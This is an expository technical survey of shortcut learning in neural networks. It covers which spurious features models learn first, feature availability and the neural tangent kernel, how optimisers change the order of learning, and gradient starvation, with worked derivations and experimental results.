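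*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* concludes that more learnable shortcuts need a smaller share of hard examples. The researchers trained BERT on 5,000 questions from SQuAD or 4,000 from RACE, and varied the share of hard questions from 0% to 100% to find the share at which it scored equally well on shortcut and hard questions. This took 70% hard questions for the first-sentence rule, 80% for the single word and 90% for lexical overlap. For word matching and type matching, BERT did better on the shortcut questions at almost every mixture.

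The two studies probably conflict because they use different tests of success. Lovering and colleagues required near-perfect use of the intended rule. The other study looked for equal scores on shortcut and hard questions, which is a less reliable sign that a model has learned that rule. For type matching, some hard questions have passages with several candidates of the right type, so even a model that had never learned the shortcut would do worse on them. By contrast, an answer in the third sentence need not be harder to find than one in the first.

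A model can also learn a shortcut in reverse. If the answer is never in the first sentence of any training passage, "skip the first sentence" becomes a reliable rule. When the share of hard training questions rose past the points where BERT scored equally on shortcut and hard questions, its scores on shortcut questions fell. This is consistent with learning to avoid the shortcut's answers, though having fewer shortcut questions to train on could also lower the scores. The paper takes equal scores to mean that the model no longer uses the shortcut, but they may only mark the point where relying on the first sentence and avoiding it balance out. A rule that is easy to learn should also be easy to learn in reverse, so the model could reach that balance sooner.

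### What makes a feature easy to pick up

Steps, examples and bits describe how learning went, but they don't explain why one feature is easier to learn than another. Two other measures are based on the feature itself.

One measure of how easy a shortcut is to learn is the number of pieces in its decision boundary, the border between inputs to which a model gives different answers. A model needs one straight cut to separate the classes if the label depends on whether a quantity is high or low, but two if it depends on whether the quantity lies in a middle band. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks relied on a feature linearly related to the label even though a nonlinearly related feature was more predictive.

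The number of pieces does not measure a feature's size, so two features that each need a single cut can still differ in availability, or how easy they are to extract. Hermann and colleagues show this with artificial data. Each example has a shortcut value and a core value, which tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign gives the right label. The researchers multiply each value by a random direction, which is a list of 100 numbers, and by a factor α, called the amplification. They then add the two resulting lists to form the input. A feature with a larger amplification takes up more of the input.

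They also change availability by nesting, which means passing a feature through several layers of a random network. A model then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

To score a trained network, they test it on 900 inputs spread evenly over the possible pairs of values. Suppose it agrees with the shortcut on a share Aₛ of these inputs and with the core feature on a share A꜀, both at least one half. Its reliance on the shortcut then comes to 2(Aₛ − A꜀). Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they subtract its reliance:

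shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

A network that agrees with the shortcut on 90% of inputs and with the core feature on 60% has a reliance of 0.6. If the optimal classifier agrees with the shortcut on 70% of inputs and with the core feature on 80%, its reliance is −0.2, so the network's shortcut bias is 0.8.

When both features were 90% predictive, eight-layer networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and when the core feature was nested more deeply than the shortcut. Purely linear networks showed little bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

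Hermann and colleagues also derive this result mathematically for very wide networks with two layers. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplifications of the two features, and μ₁ and μ₂ the distances of their class averages from zero, which grow with predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. In a network of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones alone, the difference in sensitivity has the sign of

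a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The model is therefore biased towards the feature with the larger product aμ. Since μ is 1.28 at a predictivity of 90% and 1.04 at 85%, the formula implies that the model favours the less predictive feature once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the sign gives only the direction of the bias. To study how architecture affects the size of the bias, the researchers used much larger amplification ratios, 32 and 64.

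In images, a feature's availability can depend on how much area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on images of a circle and a square whose colours each helped predict the label. When the circle was four times as large, the network relied too much on the circle, even when the square predicted the label better. In photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey.

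Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a measure of availability for ordinary datasets. They use the neural tangent kernel, a table K that records how far a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. If g is the list of labels that a rule assigns, each +1 or −1, the rule's availability is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

A rule's availability is high when examples that share a label under the rule push one another's outputs in the same direction. On bird photographs and celebrity portraits, the labels the network tended to give new images had higher average availability than the true labels. But with cross-entropy loss on the bird photographs, the gap was only 0.015, well below the spread of 0.045 between runs.

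Lim and colleagues also find that linear networks favour shortcuts, which seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues. The results differ mainly because the two papers define bias differently. In the linear case that Lim and colleagues analyse, most training examples contain the shortcut, and giving it more weight is the best way to reduce the average squared error. Hermann and colleagues subtract an optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's, so their score leaves out most of this preference.

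Availability can also wrongly predict which rule a network will rely on. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds by 40% and trained a network from scratch, it first classified every bird as a landbird, because landbirds were in the majority. The rule of classifying by background was less available than the true labels and took longer to learn at first. But as with lexical overlap, what the network learned first did not determine what it relied on later. Its answers on new images were closer to the background rule than to the true labels.

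### Whether the cost belongs to the rule or to the learner

In principle, a rule's complexity could be measured independently of the model that learns it, as the length of the shortest program that computes the rule (its Kolmogorov complexity). Marty and colleagues start from this quantity, but their estimate depends on the learning algorithm, because an algorithm can contain prior knowledge that makes a rule shorter to describe. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the structure in a dataset as what an observer with limited computing power can extract, so the amount of structure also depends on the observer.

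BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture but different pretraining, the general training on text that comes before a specific task. RoBERTa had the shorter description length in all ten comparisons above, but the ranking of shortcuts also changed. On SQuAD, the first-sentence rule had the shortest description length for BERT, while word matching had the shortest for RoBERTa. The gaps are small, between one and three times the spread across runs, but they suggest that which shortcut is easiest to learn depends on the model. If so, Premise 1 is a claim about a particular model trained in a particular way, and a 2021 result for BERT may not hold for a 2026 model.

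Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested how the amount of pretraining changes which rule a model adopts. They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the published model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model to sort sentences into two groups that a surface rule and a linguistic rule separated equally well. In one task, every sentence in one group contained the word "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing". Test sentences with only one of the two features showed which rule the model had adopted.

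When only the linguistic rule fitted the training data, nearly all the models could learn it, though those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words failed on two of the four linguistic features. When a surface rule also fitted the data, only the model pretrained on 30 billion words consistently leaned towards the linguistic rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

The researchers then replaced a few training sentences with ones that contradicted the surface rule. The 1-billion-word models switched to the linguistic rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the sentences contradicted the surface rule. The 10- and 100-million-word models needed 0.3% to 1%, and the 1-million-word models never fully switched. So models needed much more pretraining to favour the linguistic rules than to be able to learn them. But when the surface feature was sentence length, most models followed the linguistic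 rule even without contradicting examples.

Work from 2026 adds to the evidence that pretraining makes new tasks easier to learn. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, prove within their theoretical framework that better pretrained models need fewer examples to learn a new task. Training before pretraining can also help. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters that first trained on 65 million tokens (word fragments) of synthetic data then needed up to 49% fewer tokens of natural text to reach the same loss. Marty and colleagues give a reason to expect such reductions, which is that a pretrained model has already learned part of the description of a complex rule and so has fewer bits left to learn.

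These reductions weaken premise 1 only if the intended skill becomes easier to learn at a faster rate than the shortcut does. Pretraining makes shortcuts easier to learn as well. On RACE, RoBERTa needed 15% fewer bits than BERT to learn lexical overlap and about 21% fewer to learn the single word, so the relative gap between the two did not close. The single-word figures varied a great deal between runs. Neither the proof by Fukuchi and colleagues nor the synthetic-data experiment compares an intended skill with a shortcut.

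Lim and colleagues do make that comparison, for photographs of cats and dogs. In their training set, 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the labels based on colour were more available than the true ones both early and late in training, and the network's answers depended on colour. When the same network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the true labels were more available throughout, and its answers depended more on the animal than on the colour. But ImageNet includes cats and dogs, so pretraining had already taught the network much of the intended skill. Hermann and colleagues used an ImageNet-pretrained network on the bird photographs and trained only its final layer. Pretraining helped there too, but changing the background still affected how much the network relied on the bird.

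## Why gradient training picks up cheap features first

Premise 2 of the argument is that gradient training fits the "cheaper" rule first. For a small enough model, we can derive this with algebra, and the derivation shows what "cheaper" must mean for the premise to be true.

### One training step with two features

Consider a classifier that multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results:

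f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of f. The first feature, x₁, is the shortcut. It has the same sign as the label on a fraction a of the training examples, where x₁ = sy, and the opposite sign on the rest, where x₁ = −sy. The second feature, x₂, is the core feature and always has the same sign as the label, so x₂ = cy. The strengths s and c set how large each feature is in the input, like the amplification in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

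Both weights start at zero. The model then gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and under cross-entropy loss every example pushes on the score with strength 0.5. The push on a weight is the push on the score times the feature. Hard examples push the shortcut weight the opposite way from shortcut examples, so the averages over the training set are

push on the shortcut weight = ½[as − (1 − a)s] = ½s(2a − 1)

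push on the core weight = ½c

Suppose the shortcut is right on 90% of the examples and twice as strong as the core feature, so that a = 0.9, s = 2 and c = 1. The pushes are 0.8 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.6 to 1.

The difference in the model's output is larger, because the model multiplies each weight by its feature again. The contributions to the score are in the ratio s²(2a − 1) to c², or 3.2 to 1. After one step with learning rate ε, the score in favour of the right answer is 1.6ε + 0.5ε = 2.1ε on a shortcut example and −1.6ε + 0.5ε = −1.1ε on a hard one, so the first step makes the model worse on hard examples than it was before training. With a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of the right answer on hard examples falls to about 0.33 after about 230 steps and returns to 0.5 only after about 900.

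Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that a neural network's output early in training is enough to separate out the examples that contain a spurious feature. If that feature has little noise relative to its signal, it almost entirely determines the output on most examples. They use the early output to find the examples with spurious features and change how often training samples them.

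The shortcut and the core feature are equally simple in this derivation, since each takes one weight. The shortcut leads because it is strong enough to make up for being wrong on a tenth of the examples. If the two features were equally strong, the push on the shortcut would be 0.8 times the push on the core feature, so the core feature would lead. At a = 0.9, the shortcut gets the larger push only if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. Its lead also may not last. Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in purely linear networks by the end of training.

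### From two weights to a wide network

A deep network has no single weight for each feature, so the calculation needs another tool. Let g(x) be the list of slopes of the network's output for input x, one slope for each weight. A training step on another example x′ moves the weights along g(x′), which changes the output for x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The result, K(x, x′), is the neural tangent kernel, which Lim and colleagues used to measure availability. It is large when the outputs for x and x′ depend on the weights in similar ways. In the two-feature classifier, the slopes are the features themselves, so K(x, x′) = x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′.

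The mathematics is simplest under squared loss, which is half the squared difference between output and label. Let e be the list of these differences over the training set. A small step changes it to

e → e − εKe

Some patterns of error keep their shape when K acts on them and change only in size, by a factor λ. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of K, or an eigenfunction when it covers all possible inputs, and λ is its eigenvalue. Each step shrinks the error along that pattern by the factor 1 − ελ. With t standing for the number of steps times ε, the share of the error left is about

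e^(−λt)

If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the slower pattern still has about 63% of its initial error when the faster one is down to 1%, because 0.01 to the power of 1/10 is about 0.63.

The two-feature classifier with the numbers above has two patterns. The table gives each pattern's value multiplied by the correct label, so a positive number favours the right answer. The values are scaled so that their average square is 1.

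| | Fast pattern | Slow pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue, averaged over examples | 4.69 | 0.31 |
| Value on shortcut examples | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| Value on hard examples | −0.66 | 3.09 |

The fast pattern is close to the shortcut, with the right sign on shortcut examples and the wrong sign on hard ones. The slow pattern mostly corrects the output on hard examples. The eigenvalues differ by a factor of 15, so when the fast pattern has 1% of its error left, the slow one still has 74%. At that point the output is 0.91 on shortcut examples and −0.16 on hard ones, while the correct output is 1 for both.

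The kernel never changes in this classifier. In an ordinary network it changes as the weights change, but *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width.

Lim and colleagues use this theory to identify shortcuts with the eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues. They analyse a linear network trained on data that form clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that contain the shortcut. Let πₖ be the share of the data in cluster k, ‖μₖ‖ the distance of the cluster's average from zero, and V the average spread within clusters. If the cluster averages lie at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

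λₖ = V + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

Learning is faster when a cluster has a larger share of the data or a larger average. For example, with V = 0.05 and averages at distance 1, a cluster with 45% of the data has an eigenvalue of 0.50, and one with 5% has an eigenvalue of 0.10.

They also derive how much weight the fully trained network gives to each cluster's direction:

πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (V + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

In the same example the weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so the frequent cluster keeps an advantage after training. If the examples within a cluster did not vary, V would be zero and both weights would be 1. Increasing the distance ‖μₖ‖ always speeds up learning, but beyond a certain point it also lowers the final weight.

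Lim and colleagues tested whether the result carries over to nonlinear networks. They used a small convolutional network, which scans an image with learned filters, and mapped which parts of an image mattered to each of the network's eigenfunctions. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues depended on a patch planted in the corner of digit images and on the background in bird photographs.

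The constant kernel describes the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the rich regime, in which a network forms new features from its data, is more relevant to practical performance. Evidence that ordinary networks follow a similar order has to come from experiments.

### What image classifiers learn first

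Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses random batches.) They used mutual information, written I(F; Y), which is the number of bits that the network's answers F give about the labels Y. The part that the linear classifier's answers L explain is

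I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The second term is what F still adds for someone who already knows L.

One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from the last five. By the time the network matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A randomised classifier that gave as much information about the labels would have explained 31%. So the network was learning much the same thing as the linear classifier, rather than only reaching the same accuracy in a different way.

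The pattern continued beyond linear classifiers, though less clearly. A six-layer network explained 72% of the performance of an 18-layer one at the corresponding point, compared with 40% for a random equivalent. The larger network also kept what it shared with the simpler models, even after fitting every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues think this partly explains why networks work well on new data, since the simple classifier learned early is often a good one. They leave open which measure of complexity increases during training, but suspect it depends on the data, the architecture and the starting weights.

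Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training. They trained the classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on three artificial copies that preserve the statistics of the original to different degrees. They started from the same weights each time and tested every trained network on the real photographs.

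| Artificial copy | What it preserves | Steps for which accuracy matches training on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random images from one bell-shaped distribution per class | Each class's average image and how its pixels vary together | about 50 |
| Images from one generative network per class | These, and some more complex patterns | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More complex patterns, more accurately | about 2,000 |

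For the first 50 steps, a network trained on real photographs was no more accurate than one trained on coloured noise with the same averages and correlations. Networks trained on the three copies of the dataset diverged in accuracy from the one trained on the original in the expected order. This is strong evidence that the networks used the same rule early on, though equal accuracy alone doesn't prove it. A network pretrained on ImageNet learned faster but showed the same order.

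Refinetti and colleagues call this tendency distributional simplicity bias and derive it for a single artificial neuron. The neuron's weights first point along the difference between the averages of the two classes. This is also the first step in the two-feature classifier, where the averages differ in the ratio s(2a − 1) to c. Training then corrects the direction for how the inputs vary together within each class, and later for more complex statistics. The neuron separates the classes with a straight line throughout, so the function it computes never becomes more complex, even though it draws on increasingly complex properties of the data.

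Spectral bias, by contrast, is a tendency to learn functions that change slowly with the input before functions that oscillate rapidly. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for studying how models develop during training, point out that neither bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other. A shortcut could be simple in one sense and complex in the other, so we can't make a definite prediction about it from "networks learn simple things first" without specifying which sense we mean.

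### Word frequencies and word pairs in language models

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. The crudest way to do this is by how often each word occurs. A slightly better way uses pairs, so that "York" becomes likely after "New", and longer sequences allow more precise predictions. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, proved that n-gram frequencies are equivalent to the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Learning short n-grams before long ones therefore corresponds to what Refinetti and colleagues found in images. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a similar order in transformers, which learned interactions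 among few tokens before interactions among many.

The broadest test is Michaelov, Levy and Bergen's *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). They examined 1,418 copies of models saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included two architectures besides the transformer. For each copy, they compared the probabilities it gave to words in new sentences with those based on n-grams.

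In all the models, the correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, followed by pairs, triples and longer sequences up to five words. When the influence of word frequency peaked, word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. That share later fell but stayed above half even in the largest models. Larger models moved further from single-word frequencies than small ones.

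Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself determine this order. The agreement between architectures supports this idea. But all the models learned from large collections of mostly English text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the task from that of how often patterns occur in such text.

Rules learned early also leave traces in the trained model. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for small sets of weights that reproduce word-pair predictions when all other weights, except those that represent the words themselves, are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the weights outside the word representations gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with the true word-pair statistics.

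These subnetworks were at their best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions had been closest to word pairs. They were still there when training ended at step 143,000, though the correlation for a subnetwork of 500,000 weights had fallen from 0.95 to 0.92. Deleting the subnetworks from finished models badly damaged their predictions, so the models had kept the early rule and built on it. But the search also found subnetworks with lower correlations in untrained models, so some of the fit comes from the search itself.

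Word frequency is not a shortcut as defined above, because it gives the wrong answer for most words, so these results are evidence only about the order of learning. But Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier findings that large models still predict common word sequences in contexts where they should not, as a model relying on a shortcut would.

### Frequent patterns or simple ones

Much of this evidence doesn't separate how simple a feature is from how often it is useful. Single-word frequencies, for example, are simpler than five-word sequences, but they also help a model predict every word in a text, while a five-word sequence helps only where its first four words appear. Biderman and colleagues suggest that training may favour whatever occurs disproportionately often, and that frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, may happen to be simple.

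*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) isolates the effect of frequency. The researchers made two copies of a set of images and added a channel to each image, with its pixels either all on or all off. The channel agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, so across both copies the network had no reason to use it. They then duplicated images in which the channel agreed with the label. This added no new images and did not make the channel any simpler, but a network trained on the enlarged set relied on it more. In the two-feature formula, duplication raises a above 0.5 and leaves s unchanged.

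So frequency matters by itself, but the experiment does not rule out an effect of simplicity. *Complexity Matters* (2024) separately varies how complex a spurious feature is relative to the core feature and how strongly it correlates with the label. Networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Some of this slowdown may occur because less training signal remains once the network can classify most examples using the spurious feature. The networks did not always learn the two features in separate phases, and they kept the spurious one even after fully learning the core one. Methods that detect shortcuts by looking for whatever a network learns early can therefore fail.

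Morwani and colleagues study a case in which frequency cannot explain why a network relies on one feature rather than another. In their data, one feature classifies every example correctly with a single cut-off. At least one other feature also classifies every example correctly, but with a more complicated boundary, for example with one class in the middle and the other on both sides. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up relying only on the feature with the single cut-off, provided that training converges.

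The theorem is about where training ends and does not describe the order of learning. It also does not fully separate simplicity from strength, because it assumes that the classes are at least two units apart on the simple feature and at most one unit apart on any other.

Frequency and simplicity may both explain why models in the reading comprehension experiments did better on shortcut questions early in training. Looking for a name of the right type is a simple rule, and it is often useful because it also helps on many hard questions.

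### The network or the optimiser

Premise 2 explains the order in which features are learned by gradient training, but the network's design may be part of the cause. *Neural Redshift* (2024) studies untrained networks with random weights. It measures the complexity of the functions they compute in three ways: how rapidly the output oscillates, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how far it can be compressed. Networks with common components such as ReLU units tended to compute simple functions. Other activation functions or larger weights could weaken this tendency, and one redesign removed it. Transformers with random weights also produced low-complexity sequences.

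If most settings of the weights give a simple function, almost any search for weights that fit the data will tend to find a simple function. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) describes experiments in which Chiang and colleagues trained networks with several gradient-free methods and reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD. This counts against the idea that gradient descent alone explains why networks generalise. But similar accuracy on ordinary test data does not show whether the methods found the same shortcuts, or in what order they learned features.

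The kernel calculation suggests that the order in which a network learns patterns depends on both its architecture and the update rule. The architecture determines the slopes g(x), and therefore which patterns have large eigenvalues. Gradient descent learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. A different update rule could make the same network learn the patterns in a different order.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested this with Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. An update to a weight matrix can be split into separate directions, each with its own size. SGD moves the weights furthest in the direction with the largest size, whereas Muon makes all the sizes roughly equal.

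For a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, the time needed to learn each component can be derived from theory. Plain gradient descent learns components one at a time, and a component of strength σ takes a time proportional to 1/σ. With a simplified version of Muon, all components grow together at the same rate, and each is complete after a time proportional to √σ. If one component has strength 4 and another has strength 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, whereas simplified Muon takes half as long.

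To test how this affects shortcuts, Dragutinović and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and lit one extra pixel in each, at a position that depended on the digit. In training, both the shape and the pixel always indicated the correct digit. In some test images, the pixel was at the position for a different digit. The network trained with SGD relied mainly on the shape for much longer, and still relied more on the shape at the end of training. With Muon, the network began relying on the pixel earlier, and by the end of training it relied more on the pixel.

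By most measures, reading the position of one pixel is a simpler rule than recognising a handwritten digit, yet SGD favoured the digit. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to the faint pixel being a weaker feature than a shape made of many pixels. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD concentrated on it instead, and the network trained with Muon became the more accurate one on images that contained only the digit. The experiment is consistent with premise 2 if "cheaper" means that the feature is stronger, but not if it means that the rule is shorter.

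Learning features in order of strength can also help a network find a rule that covers new cases. In another experiment, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The one trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. Both experiments used small networks, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD. Theory therefore best explains the order of learning for SGD, which developers don't use for large language models.

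## What happens to the training signal once a shortcut works on every example

Suppose a network first learns a shortcut that answers every training example correctly. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either would give perfect answers. Once it follows the arrows, no hard examples are left to correct it. If premise 3 is right, too little training signal should remain for the network to learn chess.

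### How confidence shrinks the push

When there are two possible answers, let the margin m be the score in favour of the correct one. The model gives the correct answer probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). According to Grosse's formula for the slope of the cross-entropy loss, each example pushes its own margin up with strength 1 − p, so the push becomes fifty times weaker as p rises from 50% to 99%. The formula depends only on p, so it doesn't matter which feature raised p. Once the arrow has raised p to 99% for a chess position, the push towards every other useful feature of that position is also fifty times weaker than it was at 50%.

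Suppose the shortcut in the two-feature classifier is now right on every example and is still twice as strong as the core feature (a = 1, s = 2, c = 1). Every example then changes the shortcut weight twice as much as the core weight. When the model reaches 99% confidence, the shortcut weight is 1.84 and the core weight is 0.92. Without the shortcut, the core weight would have reached 2.92 after the same amount of training. On a new example where the shortcut points the wrong way, the model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.06.

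More training hardly helps. Both weights keep growing, but ever more slowly. Reaching 99% confidence from the core feature alone would take about 93 million times as long as reaching it with both features. Even then, the model would get examples with a reversed shortcut wrong, because the ratio of the weights never changes. The remaining training signal is weak and still favours the shortcut.

### A common feature and a rare one

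*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where one feature loses its training signal because another already gives the right answers. In the paper's setting, every example of one class contains a common feature, x₁, and a fraction q of them also contain a rarer feature, x₂. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least P.

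The proof assumes that the two classes activate different hidden units at the start, and shows that this remains true during training. It is then possible to follow one class separately. Let α and β be the amounts of x₁ and x₂ in a hidden unit's weights, and z the weight that carries the unit's output to the final score. An example with only x₁ has margin zα and probability p₁, and one with both features has margin z(α + β) and probability p₁₂. The two amounts grow at these rates:

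rate of α = qz(1 − p₁₂) + (1 − q)z(1 − p₁)

rate of β = qz(1 − p₁₂)

Examples with both features have the larger margin, so they push less than examples with only x₁. It follows that α grows at least 1/q times as fast as β. If β starts at no more than qα, it can never exceed qα. Training stops when zα reaches log(P/(1 − P)), and at that point zβ is at most q times as large. An example that contains only x₂ therefore gets a probability of at most

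1 / (1 + e^(−q log(P/(1 − P))))

If 10% of the class has the rarer feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the logarithm is 9.21, a tenth of it is 0.92, and the bound is 72%.

| Share of the class with the rarer feature | Bound after training to 99% | Bound after training to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

A rare feature would be slower to learn in any case, so starvation might not explain all of this. In a linear version of the model, if x₂ occurred in the same 10% of the class but x₁ were missing, x₂ would give about 99.9% confidence after the same amount of training. With x₁ present, the bound is 72%, so most of the shortfall comes from starvation.

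The theorem limits the network's confidence, though, and doesn't show that its accuracy suffers. Since β is positive, the network still assigns an example with only x₂ to the correct class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the network is unable to classify such an example. Because x₂ is weak, the network can make a mistake, but only when something else in the input favours the other class.

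Tachet des Combes and colleagues created such a conflict with photographs of cats and dogs by brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. A standard deep network trained on the altered pictures scored 100% on altered test pictures and 43.2% on untouched ones, which is worse than guessing if the two animals are equally common. They conclude that brightness, as the most frequent feature, starved the other features of gradient. The network clearly relied on brightness, but they did not measure the gradients. Changing the brightness also alters every pixel, so brightness is a strong feature as well as a frequent one.

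*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tracks gradients in models that combine pictures with other information about connected items. A dominant source of information quickly reduced the shared error, and the gradient reaching the part that handles pictures then faded. An additional training objective kept that gradient from fading. This is consistent with gradient starvation, although the gradient would also fade if the pictures had little more useful information to add.

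The term now has other uses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies it to language models that learn to reproduce given texts. It argues that common, easy tokens dominate training before the model learns the rare, informative ones, because the average gradient is much larger on easy tokens. But once a model predicts the easy tokens with near certainty, 1 − p is smaller for them than for hard tokens, so they can dominate only by outnumbering the hard ones. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term for the case where a model's sampled answers to a prompt all pass or all fail, so comparing them gives no gradient.

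### A definition for wide networks

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that followed both crescents. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes with a small gap. The network now learned a straight boundary and ignored the vertical position of the points. The boundary stayed straight even with longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two other common regularisation methods or the Adam optimiser.

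This experiment resembles the chess book example. A small change to the data made the simple rule work on every training example, and the network stopped learning the more complex one.

To define starvation exactly, Pezeshki and colleagues use the theory of very wide networks, in which the list of slopes g(x) for each input stays fixed during training. They put the lists for all training examples into a table with one row per example and multiply each row by its label, +1 or −1. A standard factorisation (the singular value decomposition) splits the table into separate patterns, which they call features. Feature j has a strength sⱼ and a weight uᵢⱼ in each example i. If mᵢ is the margin on example i, the network's response to feature j is

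zⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢⱼmᵢ

Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

where the star marks the value at the end of training. In words, making feature i stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature j.

Their theorem covers two classes and two features, under cross-entropy loss with weight decay. Each feature belongs mainly to one group of examples and appears weakly in the other group. If feature 1 is the stronger one, so that s₁² > s₂², then

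dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

and feature 1 starves feature 2.

The proof rewrites the training problem in terms of the pushes, 1 − p. Under weight decay, the final weights are a sum of the examples' slope lists, each multiplied by that example's push and label. Because feature 1 also appears a little in the second group, making feature 1 stronger raises the margins there and lowers the pushes. The second group then contributes less to the weights, and the network learns less about feature 2. The derivation is approximate and assumes the features overlap only slightly between the groups.

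That assumption does not fit the chess book, where one feature is enough to answer every example. The definition can also miss starvation between a shortcut and a core feature. In the two-feature classifier, when the shortcut is always right, the two features always occur together in the same proportion. The factorisation then treats them as a single feature, so neither can starve the other by this definition, even though the shortcut has clearly kept the core weight smaller than it would otherwise be.

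### Penalising confident answers

As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's scores:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (κ/2) Σᵢ mᵢ²

The push on an example is now 1 − p − κm, which reaches zero at a finite margin and turns negative beyond it. With κ = 0.01, that margin is about 3.4, or 97% confidence. In the wide-network theory, the terms that link the examples' pushes cancel, so each push changes independently of the others.

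Their informal explanation is that a network can reduce the loss on an example either by relying more on a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the scores of examples that the network already answers confidently, which the penalty discourages.

With spectral decoupling, the network learned the curved boundary between the crescents again. This is probably because a straight boundary gives higher scores to points farther from it, while a curved one can make the scores more equal. If so, the penalty would not help with a chess book whose arrows are all equally clear, since following the arrows would already give equal scores. In the two-feature classifier, the penalty would stop the weights from growing but leave their ratio at 2 to 1.

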